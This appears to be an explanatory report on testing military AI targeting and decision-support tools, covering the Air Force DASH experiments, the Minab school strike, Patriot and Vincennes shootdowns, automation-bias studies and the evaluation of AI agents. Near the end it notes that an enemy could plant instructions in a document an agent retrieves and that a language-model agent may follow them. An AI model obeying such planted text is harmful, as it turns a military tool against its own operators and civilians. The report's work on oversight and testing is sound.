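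Combat records can show the results of the plan a commander carried out, but not what the rejected plans would have done. If software recommends 1,000 targets and commanders reject 100 and strike the other 900, damage reports may eventually reveal mistakes among the strikes. But if 40 of the rejected targets were real missile launchers, the records may never show those 40 wrong rejections.

People tend to rate the same decision as worse when they know it ended badly, which psychologists call outcome bias. Judges should therefore see only what the decision-maker could have known at the time and score the plan before they learn the result.

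### Substitutes for a right answer

Testers can ask a panel of experienced officers to rate each plan as viable or not. High agreement within the panel can be less impressive than it looks. If two judges each approve 80% of plans at random, they will still agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, of them. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of plans on which the judges agree and p_e is the share expected by chance. Judges who agree on 84% of plans have a kappa of 0.5, which is only halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

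Adding judges helps if their mistakes are independent. The majority of three judges who are each right 80% of the time will be right about 90% of the time. But officers who went through the same schools probably share some of their mistakes.

Panels are also slow. When the AI developer Anthropic tested how well models analyse intelligence for targeting, its Claude Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes to assess a set of documents that an analyst would need 2.5 hours just to read. A judge checking the model's answer against those documents would therefore need more than 13 times as long as the model took to produce it.

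Testers can measure how closely a system's choices match those of trusted people, instead of judging each answer. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, started its In the Moment programme in 2022 for decisions on which experts disagree. Its main example is battlefield triage, where medics with too many casualties must choose whom to treat first. The approach borrows from medical imaging, where radiologists often draw the edge of an organ in slightly different places, so engineers check whether a program's outline falls within the range of the experts' outlines. In the Moment tries to identify the attributes that shape trusted people's decisions, build algorithms that match them, and find out whether experts would be willing to delegate decisions to those algorithms.

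Comparing a recommendation with the range of several commanders' choices is fairer than using one officer's choice as the reference answer, but it suits plans less well than outlines. If five commanders would go north around a minefield and five would go south, a route through the middle is within their range but is the worst option. A system that found a better plan than any of the commanders would also lose points for disagreeing with them. There is also less reason to think that agreeing with commanders means being right than there is with medics, because medics regularly see whether their patients live, while few serving commanders have fought a large missile war.

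Rule checks are much faster. A computer can check thousands of plans in seconds to confirm that each aircraft has enough fuel, each weapon can reach its target and no strike falls on a protected site. Such checks can rule out impossible or forbidden plans, but they can't show that a plan is good. They also miss problems covered by any rule the developers forgot to include. If developers use the same list of rules to generate plans, the system may propose plans that break the missing rule, and the checks won't catch them.

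Simulation is the only one of these methods that can estimate what the rejected plans would have done, although the estimate is only as good as the simulator. It also tends to overrate the plan that scores highest. Suppose software produces 300 equally good plans, and the simulator's score for each has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The top-scoring plan will be the one with the largest positive error, which will be about 14 points on average. Testers can correct for this by rerunning that plan with new random numbers, but a plan that scored well because of an error built into the simulator will score well again.

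A sensible test would combine these methods. Rule checks can remove the impossible plans, and judges can then score a random sample of the rest without knowing which plans came from software.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has compared AI with human planners in a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Henley, 2025) is the service's own account of DASH 2, which took place at an unclassified site in Las Vegas in August 2025. Six companies and one military team had two weeks to build software that picks the best available weapon for an identified target. The developers first watched crews do this unaided. The final trials compared people working with and without the software on speed, quantity and quality.

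The software made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than the unaided teams. Two companies' tools each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. Henley describes the accuracy as "on par with human performance" and reports that in one case, changing a single algorithm would have raised valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

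If a tool produced 300 options and 70% were valid, someone would have to find the 90 or so that were not. At five minutes per option, an officer would need 500 hours to check 6,000 options.

Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* reports different figures, which Major General Robert Claude gave at an Air Force Association conference. A staff using traditional methods produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced 10 in about eight seconds. That is 400 times as many per minute, so the Air Force's figure of 30 must measure something else.

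Claude added that not all of the machine's plans were viable. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather, and Claude blamed the two-week deadline, which left no time to build in every factor. It is easy to write a rule against this mistake once someone has thought of it, but until then it could be hard to spot among 300 options.

DASH 3 followed in September 2025 and required complete courses of action. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, tools from six companies competed with military personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain. The problems included planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft whose home base was damaged and protecting a disabled Navy vessel. People took about 19 minutes to produce their plans, and 48% of those plans were judged "viable and tactically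 valid". The best tool reached 97%. The AI tools were up to 90% faster than people, which would put the fastest time at about two minutes.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, acknowledged several caveats. The organisers deliberately set unfamiliar problems and put the participants under stress. Most had trained for air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They also had to work with unclassified approximations of their usual networks and data.

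Both sides received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, including spreadsheets of missile and jammer performance. People forgot or misremembered some of this under pressure, whereas Ohlund said "the computer does not forget". But the company with the 97% tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and translated all the text so its software could use them. Staff in a real crisis might not have time to do that.

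Ohlund's team set the problems and the Air Force scored the answers, so the organisation that wants the technology also judged it. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense reports who the judges were, how many people took part, how many plans were scored, or whether the judges knew which plans came from software. These details would be easy to publish, and without them outsiders can't calculate a margin of error.

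The comparison also favours the machines because the 97% comes from the best of six tools, while the 48% appears to cover all the human plans. If six equally good tools each had an 85% chance of producing a valid plan, and judges scored 33 plans from each, the highest of the six scores would average over 90% through luck alone. This effect is far too small to explain the gap between 97% and 48%, but a buyer should expect the best tool to score somewhat lower in another test.

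The share of valid options is also an odd measure of a planning staff, because a commander needs only one good plan. If each human option has a 48% chance of being valid, independently of the others, a staff that produces three has an 86% chance of including at least one valid plan. The result then depends on whether the commander picks a valid one. A fairer test would score the plan each team finally chose, on problems its members had trained for.

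DASH 3 is still good evidence that software can take in unfamiliar data and use it more reliably than people under stress. But nobody carried out the plans, and judges can call a plan valid even though a real enemy would defeat it, so the experiment is weak evidence about combat. Ohlund considered none of the six tools ready for operational use. Drafting courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in the team's model of planning.

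### The strike on the school in Minab

The teams in DASH 3 could treat their briefing documents as true, but on February 28, 2026, the first day of the Iran campaign, US planners relied on a target record that was about ten years out of date.

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran, shared a walled compound with a base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The Associated Press article *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* is the fullest public account of the strike that morning. It was a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran, and hundreds of children were probably inside when staff heard that bombs had begun falling on Tehran at about 9:40. The staff called parents to collect their children. One father picked up his 10-year-old son and offered two young relatives a lift, but they said their own father was on his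 way. About ten minutes after picking up his son, he heard the explosions.

Several munitions hit at least five buildings in the compound, and the school collapsed. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian harm, has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children, all aged 13 or younger. It estimates the total death toll at between 157 and 168. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died.

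Just Security, a law and policy site, reports that the weapon was a Tomahawk, a US Navy cruise missile. The United States is the only country in the conflict known to use Tomahawks. The missile appears to have hit the building that planners chose, so the strike would have passed a test of the missile's guidance.

The New York Times (2026) reported on March 11 how the school became a target, citing people briefed on a preliminary military investigation. The building had once belonged to the base. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets, still labelled the building as military in the data it passed to Central Command, where officers used that data to create the strike coordinates.

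Satellite images contradicted the label. By 2016, a fence separated the school from the base. The newspaper's analysis found that the watchtowers were gone, three public entrances had opened, a sports field had been painted on the asphalt, and the walls had been painted blue and pink. CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* reports that an image from December 2025, about two months before the strike, showed dozens of people apparently playing in the yard.

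A similar mistake happened in 1999, when the CIA used outdated maps and NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site, according to The New York Times.

### Conflicting accounts of the cause

In March, officials mostly blamed people and old records. Investigators had considered whether AI was responsible, but officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that a common human error probably was. The Washington Post (2026) reported the same day that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list.

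A week later, Albergotti (2026) went further in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, arguing that AI would have been unlikely to make this error. Analysts had missed both the changes in the images and public information about the school, including business listings. Software that compared old and new images or searched the web might well have caught the mistake, but only if someone had given it that task. When Vals AI, a testing company, showed AI models real satellite images of the area for *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), many of the models marked the school as a target, although the company was not measuring targeting accuracy.

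The Los Angeles Times then reported that an analyst had flagged the change in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, but in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. Others reviewed the building several times without updating the database, MIDB, which dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years late. A US official separately told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the school as early as seven years ago but that the people who developed targets did not know.

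In July, CNN reported that commanders had been warned about outdated intelligence. According to Yuan (2026), in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, a Chinese-language summary from Xinhua, both MIDB and MARS indicated that staff had to update information on Iranian targets before using it. Pentagon leaders were pressing for targets quickly, so analysts started with mobile, high-priority ones such as missile launchers and aircraft. They left many lower-priority records unchanged, including the one for Minab. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) quotes CNN's sources as saying that senior officials ignored the warnings for "expediency".

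According to a summary in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026), Bloomberg reported in September that the Pentagon's internal investigation attributed the strike to excessive trust in AI, as well as outdated intelligence and late updates of satellite images.

Most of these accounts are consistent with each other. A record was wrong, a correction did not reach it, and commanders went ahead despite a warning that the record was old. The accounts disagree about AI's role. The March and September accounts could both be right if software did not create the false label but staff relied on the software to catch such errors. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026), published on the international law blog Opinio Juris, similarly argues that AI can amplify faulty intelligence it did not create. In November, former officials told O'Connor that the AI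 systems had largely worked as programmed, while people may have been unable to keep up.

But the sources are mostly anonymous, and press reports disagree about what the AI did. The Decoder writes that Anthropic's Claude model, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times writes that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. How much AI contributed to the strike is therefore still unknown.

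### Perfect agreement with a wrong database

Suppose 2% of the records in a target database are wrong, and testers use the database as their reference. Software that simply copies the database will score 100%, although 2% of its answers are wrong. Software that studies fresh images and is always right will score 98%. If there are only two possible labels and the system's mistakes are independent of the database's, then:

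measured accuracy = a × (1 − r) + (1 − a) × r

Here a is the system's true accuracy and r is the share of reference answers that are wrong. If r is 2%, a system that is right 99% of the time would score about 97%. A copy of the reference answers would score 100%, even though it makes twice as many mistakes.

As with a flawed simulator, running more trials doesn't help, because they show only how closely the software matches the database.

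Testers therefore have to check the reference answers too, using evidence that did not come from the database. If they compared 299 randomly chosen records with recent images and found no errors, they could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the records were wrong. They should check more of the old and low-priority records, because CNN's account suggests that these were the ones nobody had updated.

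Rule checks also depend on reference data, such as the Pentagon's no-strike list of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Wes Bryant, a former official at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that people at the center knew the list was out of date. According to Bryant, the center stopped updating the list after Hegseth cut its staff.

Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that evaluators should examine the model together with its data, interfaces, operators, command structure and pace of work. The Minab case supports this, because a test of the software alone could not have revealed that the analyst's note was in a tool with no link to the database.

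### The unpublished inquiry

The US military normally assesses a strike in three stages. According to Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, the first two were complete within a week and indicated that the United States had hit the school. In the third, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant intelligence. CNN's sources said that nobody had ordered this review by early July and called that unprecedented for such a noteworthy strike. A US official said that a separate investigation by an officer from outside Central Command was meant to replace it.

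That officer submitted findings to Central Command in April. The official attributed the delay since then to failures that went back years and needed further examination. Cohen's sources said Central Command had shared the details with only a handful of officers, although crews and planners still carrying out strikes could have learned from the findings. After a US drone strike killed 10 civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon took responsibility and explained its operations in less than a month.

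In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to release the Minab school report until after the midterm elections on November 3 at the earliest. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which relays the story, adds that the report had been nearly finished for months. It was still unpublished in late November. Until it is published, testers outside the Pentagon cannot turn its findings into test cases.

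### The changes to Maven

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System since the strike, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. Central Command has also added more public information and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

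These changes address the right problem, but Maven still can't correct the authoritative databases by itself. Someone has to act on each flag and get the record changed, which is the step where an analyst's correction failed in 2019. CNN's account also suggests that the databases already contained warnings before the war and that commanders bypassed them, so more warnings will help only if someone is required to resolve them before a strike.

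Testers could measure the new checks by planting records of buildings that have changed use, then counting how many of them Maven flags and how many of those flags lead to a correction. They should also count false alarms. Suppose planners have 9,000 fixed targets on their list, 1% of them wrong, and the software flags 90% of the wrong records and 10% of the correct ones. It would flag 972 records, of which 81 would be wrong, and miss nine wrong ones. At 20 minutes per flag, resolving them all would take 324 hours, or about one day's work for 40 analysts. That seems feasible for fixed sites that planners can list long before a war.

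## Testing operators and AI together under time pressure

Forty analysts can check the flags on a long list of fixed targets in a day, but a crew facing an incoming missile may have only seconds. Suppose again that 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. Reviewers with hours to check might catch 80% of the errors and miss four, while reviewers with seconds might catch 20% and miss 16. A person would have approved every attack in both cases, so human approval alone does not show how many errors get through.

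Better software could make up for the lost checking, but to leave only four wrong attacks with hurried reviewers, it would have to make no more than five mistakes in 1,000 instead of 20. These catch rates are invented. Real rates have to come from tests with operators, because they depend on the people, the display and the situation as well as on the software.

### What an operator needs to stop an error

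To stop a wrong recommendation, an operator needs an accurate picture of the situation, knowledge of where the software tends to fail, the authority to refuse, and enough time to use all three. If each is present in 90% of cases, independently of the others, all four are present in only 66%. If there is enough time in only 30% of cases, all four are present in 22%, and this could rise to at most 30% even if the operator always had the other three.

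Speed also weakens the other three. An operator needs some information from outside the system to get an accurate picture, because the screen will often repeat the software's mistake. Calling another unit or opening a second sensor feed can take longer than the 30 seconds in the missile-defence example. Time alone isn't enough either, since a reviewer who had only the database record for the school in Minab could have studied it all day without finding the error.

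Operators need weeks of practice to learn a system's weaknesses, and an update can make that knowledge out of date immediately. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the AI policy advocacy group ARI, points out that nobody can reliably predict how a trained system will behave in unfamiliar conditions, which makes this problem harder to manage with AI than with older software.

An operator's authority over a weapon depends partly on what the weapon does if the operator does nothing. Suppose a Patriot crew has time to check one alarm in five. If the battery fires by default, as in automatic mode, it will also shoot at the false alarms the crew didn't check. If it holds fire by default, it avoids those mistakes but also doesn't fire at four out of five real missiles. The crew could approve the unchecked alarms anyway, but the result would be the same as in automatic mode.

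### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three aviators. In the first incident, the system classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. In the second, it classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The Patriot crew in the first incident had less than 10 seconds to decide, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led an Army study of the incidents. MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the soldiers who use it.

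The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, considered Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. The Board could not always establish exactly what went wrong in the friendly-fire incidents, but it found several weaknesses. The equipment for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. A battery could also be "very much alone" on the battlefield because it received so little information from other radars.

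The Board also found that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were only nine missile engagements and about 41,000 coalition flights. With 60 batteries in the field, crews had perhaps millions of opportunities to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat, so even a very rare error could kill. US crews mistakenly fired on two aircraft, which is about one in 20,500 flights but 18% of the 11 times they fired. To show in advance that the error rate was below one in 20,500 flights, testers would have needed about 61,500 flights without a mistake.

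According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where commanders would have accepted very high risks. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft. Hawley's early studies had found the mode's rules too "brittle" for this, unable to reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but changed its approach after Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991.

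The second shootdown happened even though commanders had added a human check. After the loss of the Tornado, they put launchers on standby so that someone could check again before a battery fired, but they left the batteries in automatic mode. Radar interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The battalion's tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. In automatic mode this amounted to an order to fire, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile, found none, and homed in on the F/A-18.

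An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who had not stopped the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission. According to Hawley, ballistic missiles often left too little time to ask, and it was lucky that no more came.

The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent to each engagement. It is a better safeguard than standby because an order to prepare no longer fires a missile by accident. But it doesn't give operators more time or information.

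### What the Patriot tests had missed

Tests before the war had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft. According to Hawley, engineers did not fully fix the problem, and crew training and operating procedures did not cover it. The units' culture emphasised "trusting the system without question".

Hawley's team reviewed some 20 years of Army assessments of how soldiers worked with Patriot. Early assessments dealt mainly with controls, displays and symbols, and relied heavily on questionnaires and interviews. As engineers automated more of the system, the operator's job changed from controlling it to supervising it, but the assessments stayed much the same. When tests revealed serious human errors, officials tended to describe them as isolated training problems that units could fix later. Most of these problems remained when the war began.

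After the war, the Army tested new software meant to correct many of the faults. The test crews completed their scheduled training but didn't reach its performance goals. During the test, friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were "still all-too-frequent". The request to release the software mostly ignored this, although the Army's own evaluators had concluded that the new version required more skill than the Army's training standard provided. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) quotes the Pentagon's chief tester saying much the same about a later Patriot test. In 2017 Hawley wrote that friendly-fire incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events didn't follow the script.

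Testers found the problem several times, but apparently no pass criterion for the crew and the battery together forced anyone to solve it before release. Hawley argues that analysts and testers should treat the crewed system, within its organisation, as the thing they are testing. They would also have to do this earlier than usual, because engineers have little freedom to change the design by the final tests before a major decision.

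Much of this account comes from one person, who had warned the Army in 1992 about relying on the automatic mode and may be inclined to see the shootdowns as confirmation. But the Defense Science Board also criticised the automation and the training. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article in the Texas National Security Review, instead attributes the Patriot malfunction to a disconnect between the soldiers who used the software and the contractors who wrote it, and argues that a better Army culture would not have prevented the malfunction. Tests with ordinary crews early in development would help under either explanation.

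### The USS Vincennes

The 1988 shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655 went wrong in almost the opposite way. The Aegis system aboard the *Vincennes* had broadly correct data about the airliner, but the crew misread it. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares what the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff first announced with what the Navy's investigation found.

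| | First official account | Investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Over 500 mph | 400 to 475 mph |
| Altitude | 7,000 to 9,000 feet, diving | 10,000 feet, climbing |
| Route | Outside its normal air corridor | Inside the corridor |

The crew was fighting Iranian gunboats when it mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. The ship's missiles destroyed the airliner nine miles away, little more than a minute's flight at its actual speed. The investigation report suggested that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. People who expected an attack may have read the numbers as confirming one. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that investigators also faulted an officer for not adequately verifying the information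 passed to the captain.

Software can be partly at fault even when its data is correct, because a display can make the right number hard to find under stress. *Machine Failing* argues that software development choices were central to this accident too.

Tests need cases in which the machine is wrong and cases in which it is right but the situation makes its answer hard to believe. If testers plant only machine errors, they will reward crews for being suspicious. Less trust in Patriot might have saved the Tornado, but the airliner might have been saved if the crew had paid more attention to its computer's data. The crew of the *Gettysburg* in 2024 had both faulty identification equipment and correct information that it failed to use in time.

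### Experiments on automation bias

Accidents show that misplaced trust can kill, but not how often people misplace their trust. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. After five practice rounds, each participant had to identify ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from partly or fully obscured pictures, with either 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds the participant then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change the answer. The experiment randomized whether the advice was right. It also varied whether participants were told that the adviser had been extensively tested and trained or was still being tested and trained.

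Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice, but this figure understates the advice's influence. The advice appears to have been right in half of all rounds with advice, so it would have contradicted the participant's first answer about half the time. If participants changed their answers only when the advice contradicted them, they did so in about 46% of disagreements. They had no way to know that the advice was no better than chance, because they received feedback only during practice.

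When the adviser was an AI, participants' chance of changing an answer depended on how much they knew about AI and had used it. The chance was about 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. If they are right, a one-hour introduction to an AI tool could make operators trust it too much. But the experiment compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone, so it can't show that a course would have this effect.

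The other effects were modest:

- Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the rate of changed answers by about 1.7 percentage points.
- The harder rounds raised it by about 3.5 points.
- Participants who got every practice round right changed their answers 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with over 25% for those who got every one wrong.

Changing an answer can correct a mistake. Among people who had done badly during practice, about half of the changes that affected accuracy were improvements for those with the least AI background, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most.

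Horowitz and Kahn argue that members of the public are suitable participants because fairly junior personnel do this kind of identification. But the participants had practised on five pictures, and nobody would die if they were wrong. The harder rounds also came last and combined less time with more obscured pictures, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of losing three seconds. The experiment is good evidence that people often defer to advice they can't check, but it can't be used to estimate how often a trained missile crew would catch the AI's errors.

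Training does not remove automation bias. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* concludes from an aviation case that interfaces contribute to it even among highly trained pilots. Horowitz and Kahn also cite a 2022 study that found people often blame themselves for bad results and keep relying on a poorly performing AI.

### The September 2026 hearing

On September 16, 2026, the House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing on military AI. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists five witnesses, including Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment and representatives of Amnesty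 International USA and Human Rights Watch.

The Patriot record supports the witnesses' warning. How far it applies to today's targeting staffs is something testers could measure.

AI agents will probably make checking harder. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, argue that agents leave operators with a weaker understanding of the system, less time to intervene and more work supervising it. In their view, nobody can assume human oversight "from the mere presence of an operator". Hawley similarly complained that officials counted "a warm body" at the controls as human control. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices but left supervision for later research, partly because measuring it requires experiments with people.

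### How to test the pair

Testers who plant errors to measure how many the operators stop should make some visible on the main screen and others only in a second source. Operators may catch the first kind and miss nearly all of the second. The tests should use ordinary crews with the training they would have in real operations.

Testers should also count how many correct recommendations the operators reject. The table compares three invented groups of reviewers, each given the 1,000 recommendations from the first example.

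| Reviewers | Wrong recommendations rejected (of 20) | Right recommendations rejected (of 980) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| With hours to check | 16 | 10 | 3.2 |
| With seconds, usually approve | 4 | 10 | 1.5 |
| With seconds, usually reject | 16 | 784 | 0 |

The first and third groups both catch 80% of the errors. But the third group rejects 80% of everything, so it can't tell right from wrong at all. Psychologists measure this ability with a statistic called d′ (d-prime):

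d′ = z(W) − z(R)

The measure d′ = z(W) − z(R) shows how well operators distinguish wrong recommendations from right ones. W is the share of wrong recommendations they reject, R is the share of right ones they reject, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a bell curve. More time or a better display should raise d′. Telling operators to be more careful may only make them reject more recommendations, whether right or wrong.

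To measure how time pressure affects crews' ability to catch AI errors, testers could give them 10 seconds, 30 seconds, two minutes or ten minutes per recommendation, each under a light, normal or heavy workload. Planting 30 errors in each of the 12 combinations would require 360 errors in total. About ten errors per condition are usually enough to distinguish a catch rate of 80% from one of 20%, but distinguishing 80% from 70% takes about 290 per condition. Testers also need many different crews, because 30 results from one crew mostly reflect that crew's performance.

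If testers plant errors in 10% of recommendations, they need only 3,600 recommendations to present 360 errors, but operators who keep finding errors will probably become more alert than they would be in service. The general who requested Hawley's study described a Patriot crew's work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". To test how operators perform under these conditions, some sessions have to be long and uneventful. At one planted error per eight-hour shift, presenting 29 errors would take 29 shifts.

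Tests should also present the AI's advice at the same point in the decision as operators will see it in service. Horowitz and Kahn's participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, but a targeting display may show the AI's label from the start. Testers could try the other order as well, because people who commit to an answer first may be more likely to notice when the AI disagrees with them.

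A full comparison tests operators alone, the AI alone, and both together on the same cases. Suppose that in 1,000 cases operators alone make 150 errors and the AI alone makes 50. Working with the AI, the operators correct 10 of its errors but overrule it in 20 cases where it was right, so together they make 60 errors. A test that compared only operators with and without the AI would show a 60% reduction in errors, but not that the AI made fewer errors alone.

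These results alone don't justify removing the operators. The 10 errors they corrected may have been the deadliest. If their errors are independent of the AI's, operators working alone would be right in about 42 of the 50 cases the AI got wrong, so a better display, more time or better training could help them correct many more. But if none of these changes helps, the force should stop describing the operators as a safeguard.

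Any result applies only to the crews and software version tested. CSET recommends that operators involved in lethal operations pass qualifying exams, and that units using decision-support software be recertified regularly. Planted errors would be a sensible part of both.

### Could AI help tired crews?

Supporters reply that AI could prevent mistakes by exhausted or frightened people. Software that showed the *Vincennes* crew that the approaching aircraft was climbing might have saved 290 lives. Hawley is generally pessimistic about supervising automated weapons, but accepts that a high level of automation is necessary against a large missile attack. Too little trust can also be fatal, because people who insisted on checking every shot could be overwhelmed.

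Whether AI reduces errors overall depends on four quantities. Let h be the crew's error rate without AI, g its error rate when the AI's advice is right, b its error rate when the advice is wrong, and q the share of advice that is wrong. The crew makes fewer errors with AI if:

q < (h − g) / (b − g)

Suppose a tired crew makes errors in 10% of cases when working without AI, 3% when the AI's advice is right and 80% when it is wrong. AI reduces the crew's errors as long as less than about 9% of its advice is wrong. A rested crew might have error rates of 4%, 2% and 40% in the same three conditions, so AI would help only if less than about 5% of its advice were wrong. AI can therefore be more useful to tired crews even though they catch fewer of its mistakes.

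To show that this happens in practice, testers would have to randomly assign crews to work rested or tired, with or without AI, on the same mix of cases. They would have to include some wrong AI advice and count false alarms and misses separately. They would then need to estimate q for the conditions the crew will face. With 2% of the advice wrong, the AI would cut the tired crew's error rate from 10% to about 4.5%. If jamming or camouflage made 15% of the advice wrong, the error rate would rise to almost 15%, and the crew would do better without the AI.

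## AI agents that vary, change and act on one another

A crew's measured error rate is useful only if the AI in service behaves like the AI in the test. Older software usually behaves as it did in testing, because the same version normally gives the same answer to the same input. A language model can answer the same question differently each time. An agent built on one also picks its own sources, stores information from earlier work and hands tasks to other agents, so a good test result is weaker evidence of what it will do next month.

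### Eight assumptions behind a test result

In their August 2026 study, Richard and colleagues drew their 240 testing practices from 26 public documents. They asked what each practice assumes about the system under test and found eight assumptions in four groups. They argue that agents weaken all eight.

Three assumptions concern whether testers can specify the system's behaviour in advance. Testers normally sort possible actions into classes and test an example from each. In one of the study's invented scenarios, an agent that allocates forces proposes to send a maintenance unit to another support area. It also proposes to reassign the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester who sorts actions by type would put both in the class "reassign a unit" and might test only the harmless one.

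Testers also assume that they know which inputs the system will receive. But an agent that maintains a picture of the sea around a naval task group chooses which radars and reports to consult. If testers jam one radar and the picture gets worse, they can't easily tell whether the jamming or the agent's switch to other sources was the cause. An enemy could also plant instructions in a document that the agent retrieves, and an agent built on a language model may follow them. The last assumption about specification is that the set of connected databases, tools and platforms stays fixed, but many agents can gain new ones after the test.

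Three more assumptions concern stability. Testers treat repeated trials as samples from one unchanging process, like tosses of the same coin. In the study's planning scenario, two staffs give an agent identical inputs and receive different plans, though neither staff has made a mistake. Both plans may be good, but a commander can learn little about one from a high rating for the other.

Testers also assume that their evidence stays valid until someone declares a change to the system. The naval agent passes its picture from one watch to the next, and mixes its own inferences with sensor data. Suppose it infers on Monday that a fishing boat is reporting ships' positions to the enemy. By Thursday the picture may label the boat a spotter, and the officer on duty has no way to know that this began as a guess. The software's version number hasn't changed since the test, so under normal practice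 the agent would not be retested. Freezing the agent's memory would keep the test valid, but the officers would lose the continuity that makes the agent useful.

Such evidence could expire quickly. Suppose 299 error-free trials have shown that an agent's failure rate is below 1%, and its growing memory then changes its answers in 1% of cases each week. After ten weeks, about 10% of its answers would differ from the tested ones. The new answers might be better, but they might all be wrong, so the old trials would now show only that the failure rate is below about 11%. Richard and colleagues therefore want test evidence to carry expiry conditions.

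The last assumption about stability is that the objective stays the same. An agent that coordinates several levels of command may reorder their priorities because new intelligence has arrived or because it has misread the commander's intent. The new list can look the same in both cases.

Testers also assume that testing each part of a system shows how the whole will perform. In another scenario, a planning agent assigns supply, strikes and reconnaissance to three subagents. Each may return a plan that is sound on its own, but the supply plan could assume that the force moves on Tuesday while the strike plan assumes Sunday. Testing each subagent separately would not reveal the conflict.

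The eighth assumption, that a person can supervise the system, is the one that the study left for later research.

Richard and colleagues identify where the reasoning from test results to real use is weak, but they can't tell how often it fails. They ran no tests of their own and inferred most of the problems from how agents work. They also used only public documents, mainly American, British and NATO ones, so classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems.

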